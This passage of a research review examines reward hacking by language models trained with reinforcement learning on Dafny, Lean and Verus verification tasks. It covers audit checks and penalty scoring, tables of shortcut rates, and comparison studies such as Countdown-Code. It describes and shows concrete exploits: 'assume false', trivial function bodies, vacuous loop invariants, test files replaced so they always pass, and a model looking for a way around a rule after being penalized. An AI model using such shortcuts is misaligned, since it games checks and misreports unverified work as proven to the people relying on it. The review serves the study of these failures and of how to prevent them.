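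### Two checks on every submission

The first check compares method signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations with those in the original specification. Tan used a simpler comparison that ignored only differences in spacing. The first check compares parsed clauses, so a model can reorder them or rename a local variable without failing. In annotation repair, the executable code must also stay the same.

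The second check looks for anything the program assumes instead of proving. It rejects assumptions, axioms, lemmas without proofs and markers that exclude code from verification, unless they were already in the task.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are not equally trustworthy. A comparison with the correct specification can be complete because that specification is known, while the search for assumptions depends on someone having listed every relevant construct in the language.

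### How the score ranks a shortcut

The score starts from $\rho$, the weighted share of proof obligations that the submission meets. An obligation is one condition the verifier has to prove, such as a postcondition or the safety of an array access. The team fixes the list for each task before the model writes anything. In code generation, a postcondition has four times the weight of a loop invariant. The full score is

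$$s = \rho + 2\,[\text{sound full proof}] - 1\,[\text{specification altered}] - 3\,[\text{proof check failed}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four cases show the resulting order:

| Submission | Share of obligations met | Bonus | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound full proof | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Verifier accepts, but the specification was altered | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
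| Verifier accepts, but the program assumes its goal | 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

The last score is a maximum, since a program that assumes its goal may also meet fewer obligations or alter the specification.

The ranking depends on withholding the bonus when the specification has changed. If the bonus required only the verifier's acceptance, a submission with an altered specification would score 2, more than any honest partial proof.

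A model that never submits anything scores −1.5. Ma and colleagues describe this as worse than any genuine attempt and better than any dishonest one. By their numbers, submitting nothing is better than assuming the goal but worse than altering the specification, which scores 0 if the submission meets every obligation and −1 if it meets none.

Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight attempts, one ends by assuming its goal and the other seven are honest partial proofs that score 0.6. A reward for any accepted program would give the shortcut an advantage of +2.65. A pass-or-fail reward that requires a clean audit would give all eight attempts 0, so the model would learn nothing from the group. With the partial-credit score, the shortcut gets an advantage of −2.65 and each honest attempt gets +0.38.

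However, the penalty misses some shortcuts because only the best submission counts. A model that first assumes the goal and later finds a real proof still gets a reward of 3. GRPO then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the rejected shortcut.

Large penalties can also distort training. In an earlier version, the team trained a second network to predict the reward. It learned to predict the penalties, which are easy to guess from a program's surface features, but not how much of the proof was complete. The training reward rose while the share of held-out problems solved fell. GRPO does not need a second network to predict the reward.

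### Audited results by model size

Each percentage in this table is the share of held-out DafnyBench problems that ended in a strict pass, meaning that both the verifier and the audit accepted the final submission. Each problem was given one multi-turn attempt.

| Model size | Repair, before | Repair, after | Code generation, before | Code generation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 10.5% | 22.6% | 13.9% | 27.0% |
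| 4B | 26.6% | 51.6% | 43.4% | 52.5% |
| 8B | 38.7% | 53.2% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| 14B | 36.3% | 51.6% | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| 35B | 67.4% | 76.7% | 66.1% | 93.5% |

The 4B, 8B and 14B models finish within a few problems of one another. Ma and colleagues explain that these models write correct invariants but run out of turns before completing the proof. The 35B model is also from a newer generation of Qwen, so its lead is not due to size alone. All the scores after training may be slightly high, because the team chose the best checkpoint using the same held-out problems.

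On SWE-Proof, the 35B model went from 56.3% to 100% in code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% in annotation repair. None of the smaller models got above 3.4% in annotation repair.

The team also trained the 35B model with a pass-or-fail reward, keeping the other settings the same. It reached 71.0% in code generation (88 of 124 problems), compared with 116 problems when trained with the full score. In annotation repair, the two rewards produced almost equal results, at 97 and 99 of 129 problems.

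According to Ma and colleagues, the pass-or-fail reward falls behind because it gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model solved about two thirds of the problems in both tasks, so such groups should be about equally common in both. In the code-generation run with the pass-or-fail reward, the model that completes proofs was also trained with that reward, which may account for some of the gap. Each reward had only one run per task.

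The Dafny training carried over to Verus, which the model had not seen in training. On a set of 93 short Rust problems, its success rate in code generation rose from 17.2% to 36.6% (16 problems to 34). Annotation repair rose only from 8 to 11 of 84 problems, which could easily be chance. After training, 70% of the model's turns in Verus code generation contained no action that the software could carry out, up from 51%, so the gain came from the attempts that did produce a usable program. The team doesn't report how often the Verus submissions failed the audit, so we can't tell whether the habit of following the rules transferred along with the proving skill.

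### How often submissions failed the audit

At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The rate fell in every DafnyBench run and was close to zero at the end for the 35B model. In SWE-Proof code generation, it ended at 0.4%. The team shows the other rates only as curves.

In two later runs, the 35B model had to repair the actual Python project as well as write a verified Nagini program. In the median training step, 0.8% of submissions failed the audit in one run and 0.4% in the other. No submission in either run failed the check for assumptions. Both runs started from models that had already trained with the audit, so these figures don't measure the audit's effect.

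Ma and colleagues describe the starting rate as how often an untrained model rewrites a contract it was told to leave alone. Judging from the logged episodes, the rate also appears to include a lot of accidental damage.

In one case, the model had to restore the invariants of a method that removes odd numbers from an array. It first replaced the given `for` loop with a `while` loop, which broke the rule against editing the code. Two turns later it worked out the missing invariant but submitted an essentially empty program, which Dafny accepted because it contained almost nothing to check. The audit found the specification missing, and the submission scored −0.6. That is the 0.4 it had earned for obligations minus 1, which confirms that the bonus was withheld. On its next turn, the model submitted the original program with the right invariants and earned 3.

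The empty program passed the verifier and failed the audit, but it looks like a formatting mistake. In another episode, the model pasted its own reasoning into the program file, and the audit rejected four submissions for damaging the original program. Near the end of that episode, the model wrote that its lemma calls were being treated as executable code, so at least one rejection may have been for ordinary proof work.

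A third episode contains a real shortcut, although the task was impossible. In shortened form, with names changed:

```dafny
method SquareBetween(low: nat, high: nat) returns (root: nat)
  requires high - low > 2
  ensures low < root * root < high
{
  assume false;        // the model's code
}
```

When `low` is 4 and `high` is 8, the method must return a number whose square lies strictly between them, but no such number exists. The model recognized this, explained it in a comment and added the assumption. Dafny reported success. The submission scored −3 because it met every obligation but failed both checks. The model had also left out an unrelated method, which counted as altering the specification.

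On the next turn, the model noted that the list of forbidden constructs named `assume false` and discussed assuming the postcondition itself instead, but it reached its output limit before submitting anything. The audit is supposed to reject any added assumption, so this would probably have failed too. Still, the model was searching for a way around the rule after its first penalty. It had also correctly diagnosed the task as faulty, which a programmer would have wanted to know, but the reward gave it no credit for that.

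The audit-failure rate therefore differs from the shortcut rate for LongCat's prover, where 71% of raw passes broke the rules. It is a share of all submissions, including those the verifier rejected, and it counts accidents. To estimate a shortcut rate, the team would need to count the submissions that the verifier accepted and the audit rejected, then separate out cases like the empty program. The team could do this without more training because it logged both verdicts and the program text for every submission.

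### What can still pass the audit

An unchanged specification can still be too weak, as in Tan's cowbell task. In a SWE-Proof problem about renaming a database table, the postconditions require an empty list of operations if the name is unchanged and a non-empty list otherwise. A program that returned `[1]` for every changed name would satisfy them. In the logged episode, the trained model instead produced one operation for the table and one for each related table, as the description implied, which is encouraging but is only one case.

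Code generation may also have a more serious gap. To create these tasks, the team removed the bodies of functions as well as methods. If a postcondition mentions such a function, the model gets to decide what it means:

```dafny
function Factorial(n: nat): nat        // the model writes the body

method Compute(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == Factorial(n)            // protected by the audit
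```

The model could define `Factorial` as 0 for every input and have `Compute` return 0. The specification comparison covers signatures and conditions but not function bodies, so both checks would presumably pass. LongCat's prover similarly redefined divisibility.

Indirect evidence suggests that trivial programs did not dominate. In the 35B model's DafnyBench code generation runs, submissions averaged about 2.6 loop invariants, not far below the 3.0 in the benchmark's reference proofs. A model that mostly returned constants would need almost none. Running the accepted programs on ordinary test cases would test this more directly.

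The credit for partial proofs has a loophole of its own. In one episode, the model had to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. It first submitted a method that works only on sorted arrays, with this loop:

```dafny
while i < j
  invariant 0 <= i < j < nums.Length     // Dafny cannot prove this
```

Dafny reports that the invariant fails but still assumes it when checking the code after the loop. By then `i` is no longer less than `j`, which contradicts the invariant. Dafny can prove anything from a contradiction, so every obligation on the fixed list counts as met. This wrong program scored 1.0. A correct program that the model submitted two turns later scored 0.67 until the second model added the missing annotations.

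This isn't a proof shortcut, because the verifier rejects the program and it never earns the bonus of 2. But when no attempt in a group verifies, GRPO would favor such a program over an honest partial proof. The effect seems to have been limited, since the training reward and the share of held-out problems solved rose together in all the main runs.

The team found and closed a similar loophole in annotation repair, where the score also depends on whether the model's annotations imply those of a reference proof. At first they inserted each reference invariant into the loop. Programs with only vacuous invariants then passed most of these tests, because the verifier can assume an invariant while checking that the loop preserves it. Testing each reference invariant as a separate assertion cut these programs' pass rate by about two-thirds.

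### Did the audit cause the decline?

The audit may well have reduced cheating, but the experiments can't establish this because every reported run used it. The pass-or-fail run also required a clean audit before giving any reward, so it shows the benefit of partial credit but not what the model would do if the verifier's acceptance were enough to earn a reward.

The penalty is one plausible cause of the fall in audit failures. Another is that training made the model better at returning complete, properly formatted programs, which would reduce accidental damage under almost any reward. Audit failures from the pass-or-fail run would help separate the two causes, since a shortcut in that run earned the same zero as an ordinary failure, but the team reports only the share of problems solved in that run.

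Other Dafny experiments don't fill this gap. Huang and colleagues kept their rule against `assume` statements and code changes in all their comparison runs. In Yan and colleagues' verification-only runs, the models wrote their own specifications, which gave them a different opportunity to cheat.

The best controlled evidence comes from outside program verification. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. The system uses ten features of each request, so a program can work out exactly which ones determined the decision. The team trained copies of the model with different checkers. An exact checker also scored every output, but its scores did not affect the reward.

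One faulty checker tested whether the features a model cited were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. After 150 training steps, its average score from the faulty checker was 0.940, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact score rose to an average of 0.871. The starting model and training method were the same, so the difference can be attributed to the checker. In ten repeat runs under other conditions, training with this kind of checker always led to a lower true score than exact training, though the gap varied.

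*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a much larger effect. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on a program's verdict. After GRPO training with a faulty verifier, the share of all answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Among accepted answers, the share that were incorrect rose from 56% to 98%. All five repetitions moved in the same direction, and each needed only 320 sampled answers. But more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before training, so the experiment shows how fast training can amplify an established shortcut and doesn't measure how often one appears.

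Both results make it likely that removing the audit would increase shortcuts, but neither is enough to predict the rate in Dafny. Measuring that rate would take one more training run, in which the audit records violations without affecting the reward. Ma and colleagues could use a smaller model for this, since those train on a single eight-GPU machine in a day or two.

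## How shortcut rates change with training and model size

Reported shortcut rates range from zero to nearly 100%, but the studies counted different things. In the table, "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, and the last column shows whether each study counted shortcuts before or after a check that removes them.

| System | Size | Training | Shortcut | Rate | Denominator | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
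| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B | Expert iteration and RL | `apply?` bug | 9–57% (2–13 of 23) | PutnamBench problems solved | Before |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671B | Expert iteration and RL | None found | 0 of 49 | PutnamBench problems solved | Before |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tree search | 7B | Frozen during the test | Gap left by `apply?` | 43% (19 of 44) | PutnamBench problems accepted | After a search for `sorry`, before the axiom audit |
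| Goedel-Prover-V2, tree search | 8B | Frozen during the test | None found | 0 of 36 | PutnamBench problems accepted | After a search for `sorry`, before the axiom audit |
| Kimina-Prover | 72B | RL | `native_decide`, if forbidden | 5.6% (11 of 197) | Released proofs | After |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, old reward | 560B | RL | Nine patterns | 71% (713 of 999) | Raw passes | Before |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, repaired reward | 560B | RL | Not broken down | 29% (203 of 702) | Raw passes | Before |
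| AlphaVerus without its critique stage | 70B | New prompt examples only | `assume(false)` | One program, later nearly all | Newly accepted translations | Before |
| VeruSAGE-Bench agents | Undisclosed | None on these tasks | Assumptions, illegal edits | 2–14% | Tasks | Before |
| Tan's first Dafny run | 7B | RL | Weak specifications in the tasks | Unknown | Five tasks inspected | After |
| Re:Form, verification reward | 0.5B–14B | RL | Weak specifications by the model | 60–78% | Raw passes | Before |
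| SpecRL, test-based reward | 7B | RL | Weak specifications by the model | About 44% | Raw passes | Before |
| Ma and colleagues | 1.7B–35B | RL with an audit | Broken rules, including accidents | 10–45% at the start, near zero at the end for 35B | All submissions | Before |

The two LongCat rows use the same 1,024 problems and checks, and the two tree-search rows use the same benchmark, Lean version and number of attempts. The agents within the VeruSAGE-Bench row can be compared with one another, as can the model sizes within the Re:Form row.

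Most of the other rates can't be compared directly. LongCat's 71% is a share of accepted proofs, while the 43% for DeepSeek's 7B model in tree search is a share of problems and counts only those with a spurious proof and no genuine one. The rate for Ma and colleagues includes submissions that Dafny rejected. In the Re:Form row, a weak specification may only mean that the model couldn't write a better one.

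### Three claims about training

One logged example is enough to show that shortcuts appear during training, and LongCat, Tan's run and DeepSeek's spurious miniF2F proof each provide one. None of them shows that training created the behavior, since the VeruSAGE-Bench agents cheated without any training on their tasks.

Showing that the shortcut rate rises with more training requires counts from at least two stages. In Re:Form, which has such counts, the share of raw passes with weak specifications rose at every model size when training rewarded verification alone. The shortcut rate probably rose in LongCat too, because the pass rate surged around step 80, but the team counted shortcuts under the old reward only at step 100. The share hardly changed in SpecRL, and audit failures fell in the runs by Ma and colleagues.

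The amount of training predicts little about shortcut rates unless one also knows the reward. In the 35B runs by Ma and colleagues, for example, audit failures fell during training even though the model became more persistent, which gave it more chances to cheat. Early in training it gave up after 9–17% of failed first submissions, and late in training it almost never did.

Showing that training causes a rise in shortcuts requires training copies of one model with different rewards. LongCat comes close, because its runs with the old and repaired rewards shared their first 80 steps and ended with very different shortcut rates. In Re:Form, two rewards also produced different rates from the same supervised models. DeepSeek published no such comparison, so we can only infer, though with good reason, that training taught its 7B model the `apply?` trick.

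A cleaner experiment uses logic puzzles. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models a list of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The model writes the rule as a small logic program. A weak checker tests only whether the program labels the listed trains correctly, so this non-rule passes:

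```prolog
eastbound(train0).
eastbound(train3).
```

A strict checker renames the trains and tests the program again. A real rule still works, while a list of names does not.

The team trained two identical models, one with each checker. With the weak checker, a gap opened partway through training between the model's reward and its score from the strict checker, and it kept widening. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is only one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but it resembles Tan's cowbell task. In both, the output is valid and the model tampers with nothing, but the formal requirement is too weak.

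### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose that a model uses a shortcut in a share $s$ of its attempts, on any problem, and that the shortcut always passes. Its honest attempts pass with probability $q$. After each round, developers retrain the model until it produces the two kinds of attempt in the proportions found among the accepted outputs. The new share $s'$ then satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

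For example, if one attempt in 1,000 uses the shortcut and 10% of honest attempts succeed, about 100 honest attempts pass along with the shortcut, which makes up 1% of the accepted outputs. In the next round, about 10 attempts in 1,000 use the shortcut and about 99 honest ones pass, so its share rises to 9%. The table starts from a share of 0.1% each time.

| Updates | Honest attempts pass 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
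|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.15% | 1.6% | 91% |
| 6 | 0.19% | 6% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.23% | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.29% | 51% | Over 99.9% |

The shortcut becomes more common during training because it succeeds more often than honest attempts, even though it never receives more reward than an honest success. Its use grows fastest on problems where honest attempts rarely succeed, and barely grows on easy ones.

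The calculation is closest to expert iteration. GRPO takes smaller steps, so an "update" here may correspond to many training steps. Shortcuts can also spread slowly at first under GRPO, since a shortcut with a 0.1% chance per attempt appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight. This should produce a long period with few shortcuts followed by a surge, as in LongCat's run. Real models also get better at honest proofs during training, which raises $q$ and slows the shortcut's spread. A shortcut that works only on certain problems, like DeepSeek's, spreads less than the calculation predicts.

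In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, wrong answers that the verifier accepted were at first only slightly more common than correct ones, but they displaced the correct answers in 20 updates.

### Seeding a shortcut in ordinary code

Researchers can measure true success more easily in ordinary programming than in formal verification. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a task around an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it may edit both. The reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate calculation, which never affects training, determines whether the model solved the original puzzle.

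The team first trained eight small open models with GRPO alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the puzzle. The team then added a stage before GRPO in which models imitated solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test, and fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were cheats.

After this stage, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, cheating rates peaked at 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In a final test, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its answers, or 85% with more random sampling. In a control run, the researchers removed the cheating examples before applying the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

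The claim that 1% contamination leads large models to nearly 100% cheating is based on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned to cheat.

Lean provers often learn from other provers' accepted proofs, so the same thing could happen with them. But contaminated data may not be enough, since Goedel-Prover-V2 apparently learned from DeepSeek-Prover-V2's output without learning to exploit the `apply?` bug. The Countdown shortcut was also unusually easy to reuse, because replacing the test with one that always returns true works on every puzzle. `assume(false)` is just as general, but the `apply?` bug is less so.

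Khalifa and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever the model cheated. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. I would not expect this to carry over to hard proofs, because a shortcut that still earns 0.25 has a higher expected reward than honest attempts that succeed 10% of the time. The audit reward of Ma and colleagues avoids this problem by giving a negative score to a program that assumes its goal.

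### When models learn to cheat slowly

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports much less cheating. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker, plus one secure checker, and trained mainly Qwen3 8B and 14B on them. Across many variations of reinforcement learning, the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure checkers' scores grew five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the cheating, because many of the "hacks" were honest attempts with bugs that a faulty checker missed.

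The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily generalize cheating from one problem to another. But Qwen3-8B cheated heavily in Countdown-Code, so the environment must matter too. In Countdown-Code, the models had seen a demonstration of one trick that always worked. EleutherAI's models had to work out a different trick for each checker from hints in the problem description. A Lean or Dafny training run normally uses one checker for all problems, so it is more like Countdown-Code if that checker has a general loophole. If the only loopholes are obscure, EleutherAI's result is the better guide.

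### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user would not want. In one, a programming task included a test with a wrong expected answer, and the model could pass the test only by writing code to match that answer.

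The later model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, and its earlier model had already been trained on the written reasoning of two RL-trained models.

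The same study found that reasoning budget, meaning how long a finished model thinks before answering, had a weakly positive effect on how often models cheated. This is not evidence about the effect of longer training. All six models cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of reasoning.

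Helff and colleagues found a stronger effect on their train puzzles. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models they tested, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 from the easier half.

These results make it plausible that a prover would find more loopholes with more reasoning effort. But more effort also produces more proofs without shortcuts, and none of the Lean, Dafny or Verus studies has counted shortcuts at different levels of reasoning effort.

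### Model size

Re:Form gives the best comparison of model sizes with a formal verifier, because all five models had the same data, output format and number of attempts. The table shows the share of verified outputs whose specification fell short of the reference.

| Size | Supervised training only | RL on verification | RL with the reference reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 46% | 78% | 54% |
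| 1.5B | 47% | 69% | 44% |
| 3B | 45% | 64% | 40% |
| 7B | 48% | 66% | 36% |
| 14B | 46% | 60% | 36% |

Model size made no difference to the rate of weak specifications before reinforcement learning, but afterwards the smaller models generally had higher rates. This agrees with the amplification calculation, in which a shortcut spreads faster when honest success is rarer. But these are single runs, and even the largest model is small by current standards.

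DeepSeek's results point the same way, but three other differences could explain why the known spurious PutnamBench proofs all came from the 7B model:

- **Output mode.** The 7B model's 23 solutions came from the mode without written reasoning, and the 671B model's 49 came from the mode with it. Nobody has published an audit of the 16 problems that the 671B model solved without reasoning.
- **Sample budget.** Both models had 1,024 attempts per problem, but the 7B model solved fewer problems honestly. It therefore had more problems on which many failed attempts could end in a spurious pass.
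- **Training data.** DeepSeek built the 7B model on its earlier prover and the 671B model on its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3, so the two had learned from different data before they began training as V2 provers.

Ma and colleagues trained models of five sizes, but their results can't isolate the effect of size either. The 35B model belonged to a newer generation of Qwen, it trained on four to eight times as many episodes per step as the smaller models, and its responses could be two to three times as long. They state that the starting rate of audit failures depended on size, but don't say in the text which sizes failed most.

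Models of nearly equal size can differ just as much. In the tree-search audit, DeepSeek's 7B model produced 19 spurious solutions and Goedel's 8B model produced none. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, while Qwen2.5-7B did so only after exposure to the contaminated examples.

Countdown-Code's other results on model size are hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B had shortcut rates below 20% when cheating made up 1.2% of the training examples, but Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% when cheating made up 5% or more of a smaller set of 2,000 examples. The low rates therefore don't establish that small models resist learning to cheat. Training also differed by size, since Countdown-Code updated all the weights of the 3B and 4B models but only a small set of added weights in the 7B and 8B models.

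The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is also mixed, according to Rogero (2026), *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A report by the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Claude models. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less cheating in more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on the evaluator METR's software tasks than any other public model tested on the same setup.

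Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A more capable model can find more loopholes but needs them less often. Rogero cites evidence that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

Difficulty alone doesn't produce shortcuts, though. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* also tested DeepSeek's 7B model on two sets of physics problems. The model solved at most about 36% of one set and 17% of the other, yet the audit found no spurious passes. On the first set, the model wrote something resembling the known exploit for one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. The paper suggests that the model lacked the knowledge of the physics library needed to build a working exploit there.
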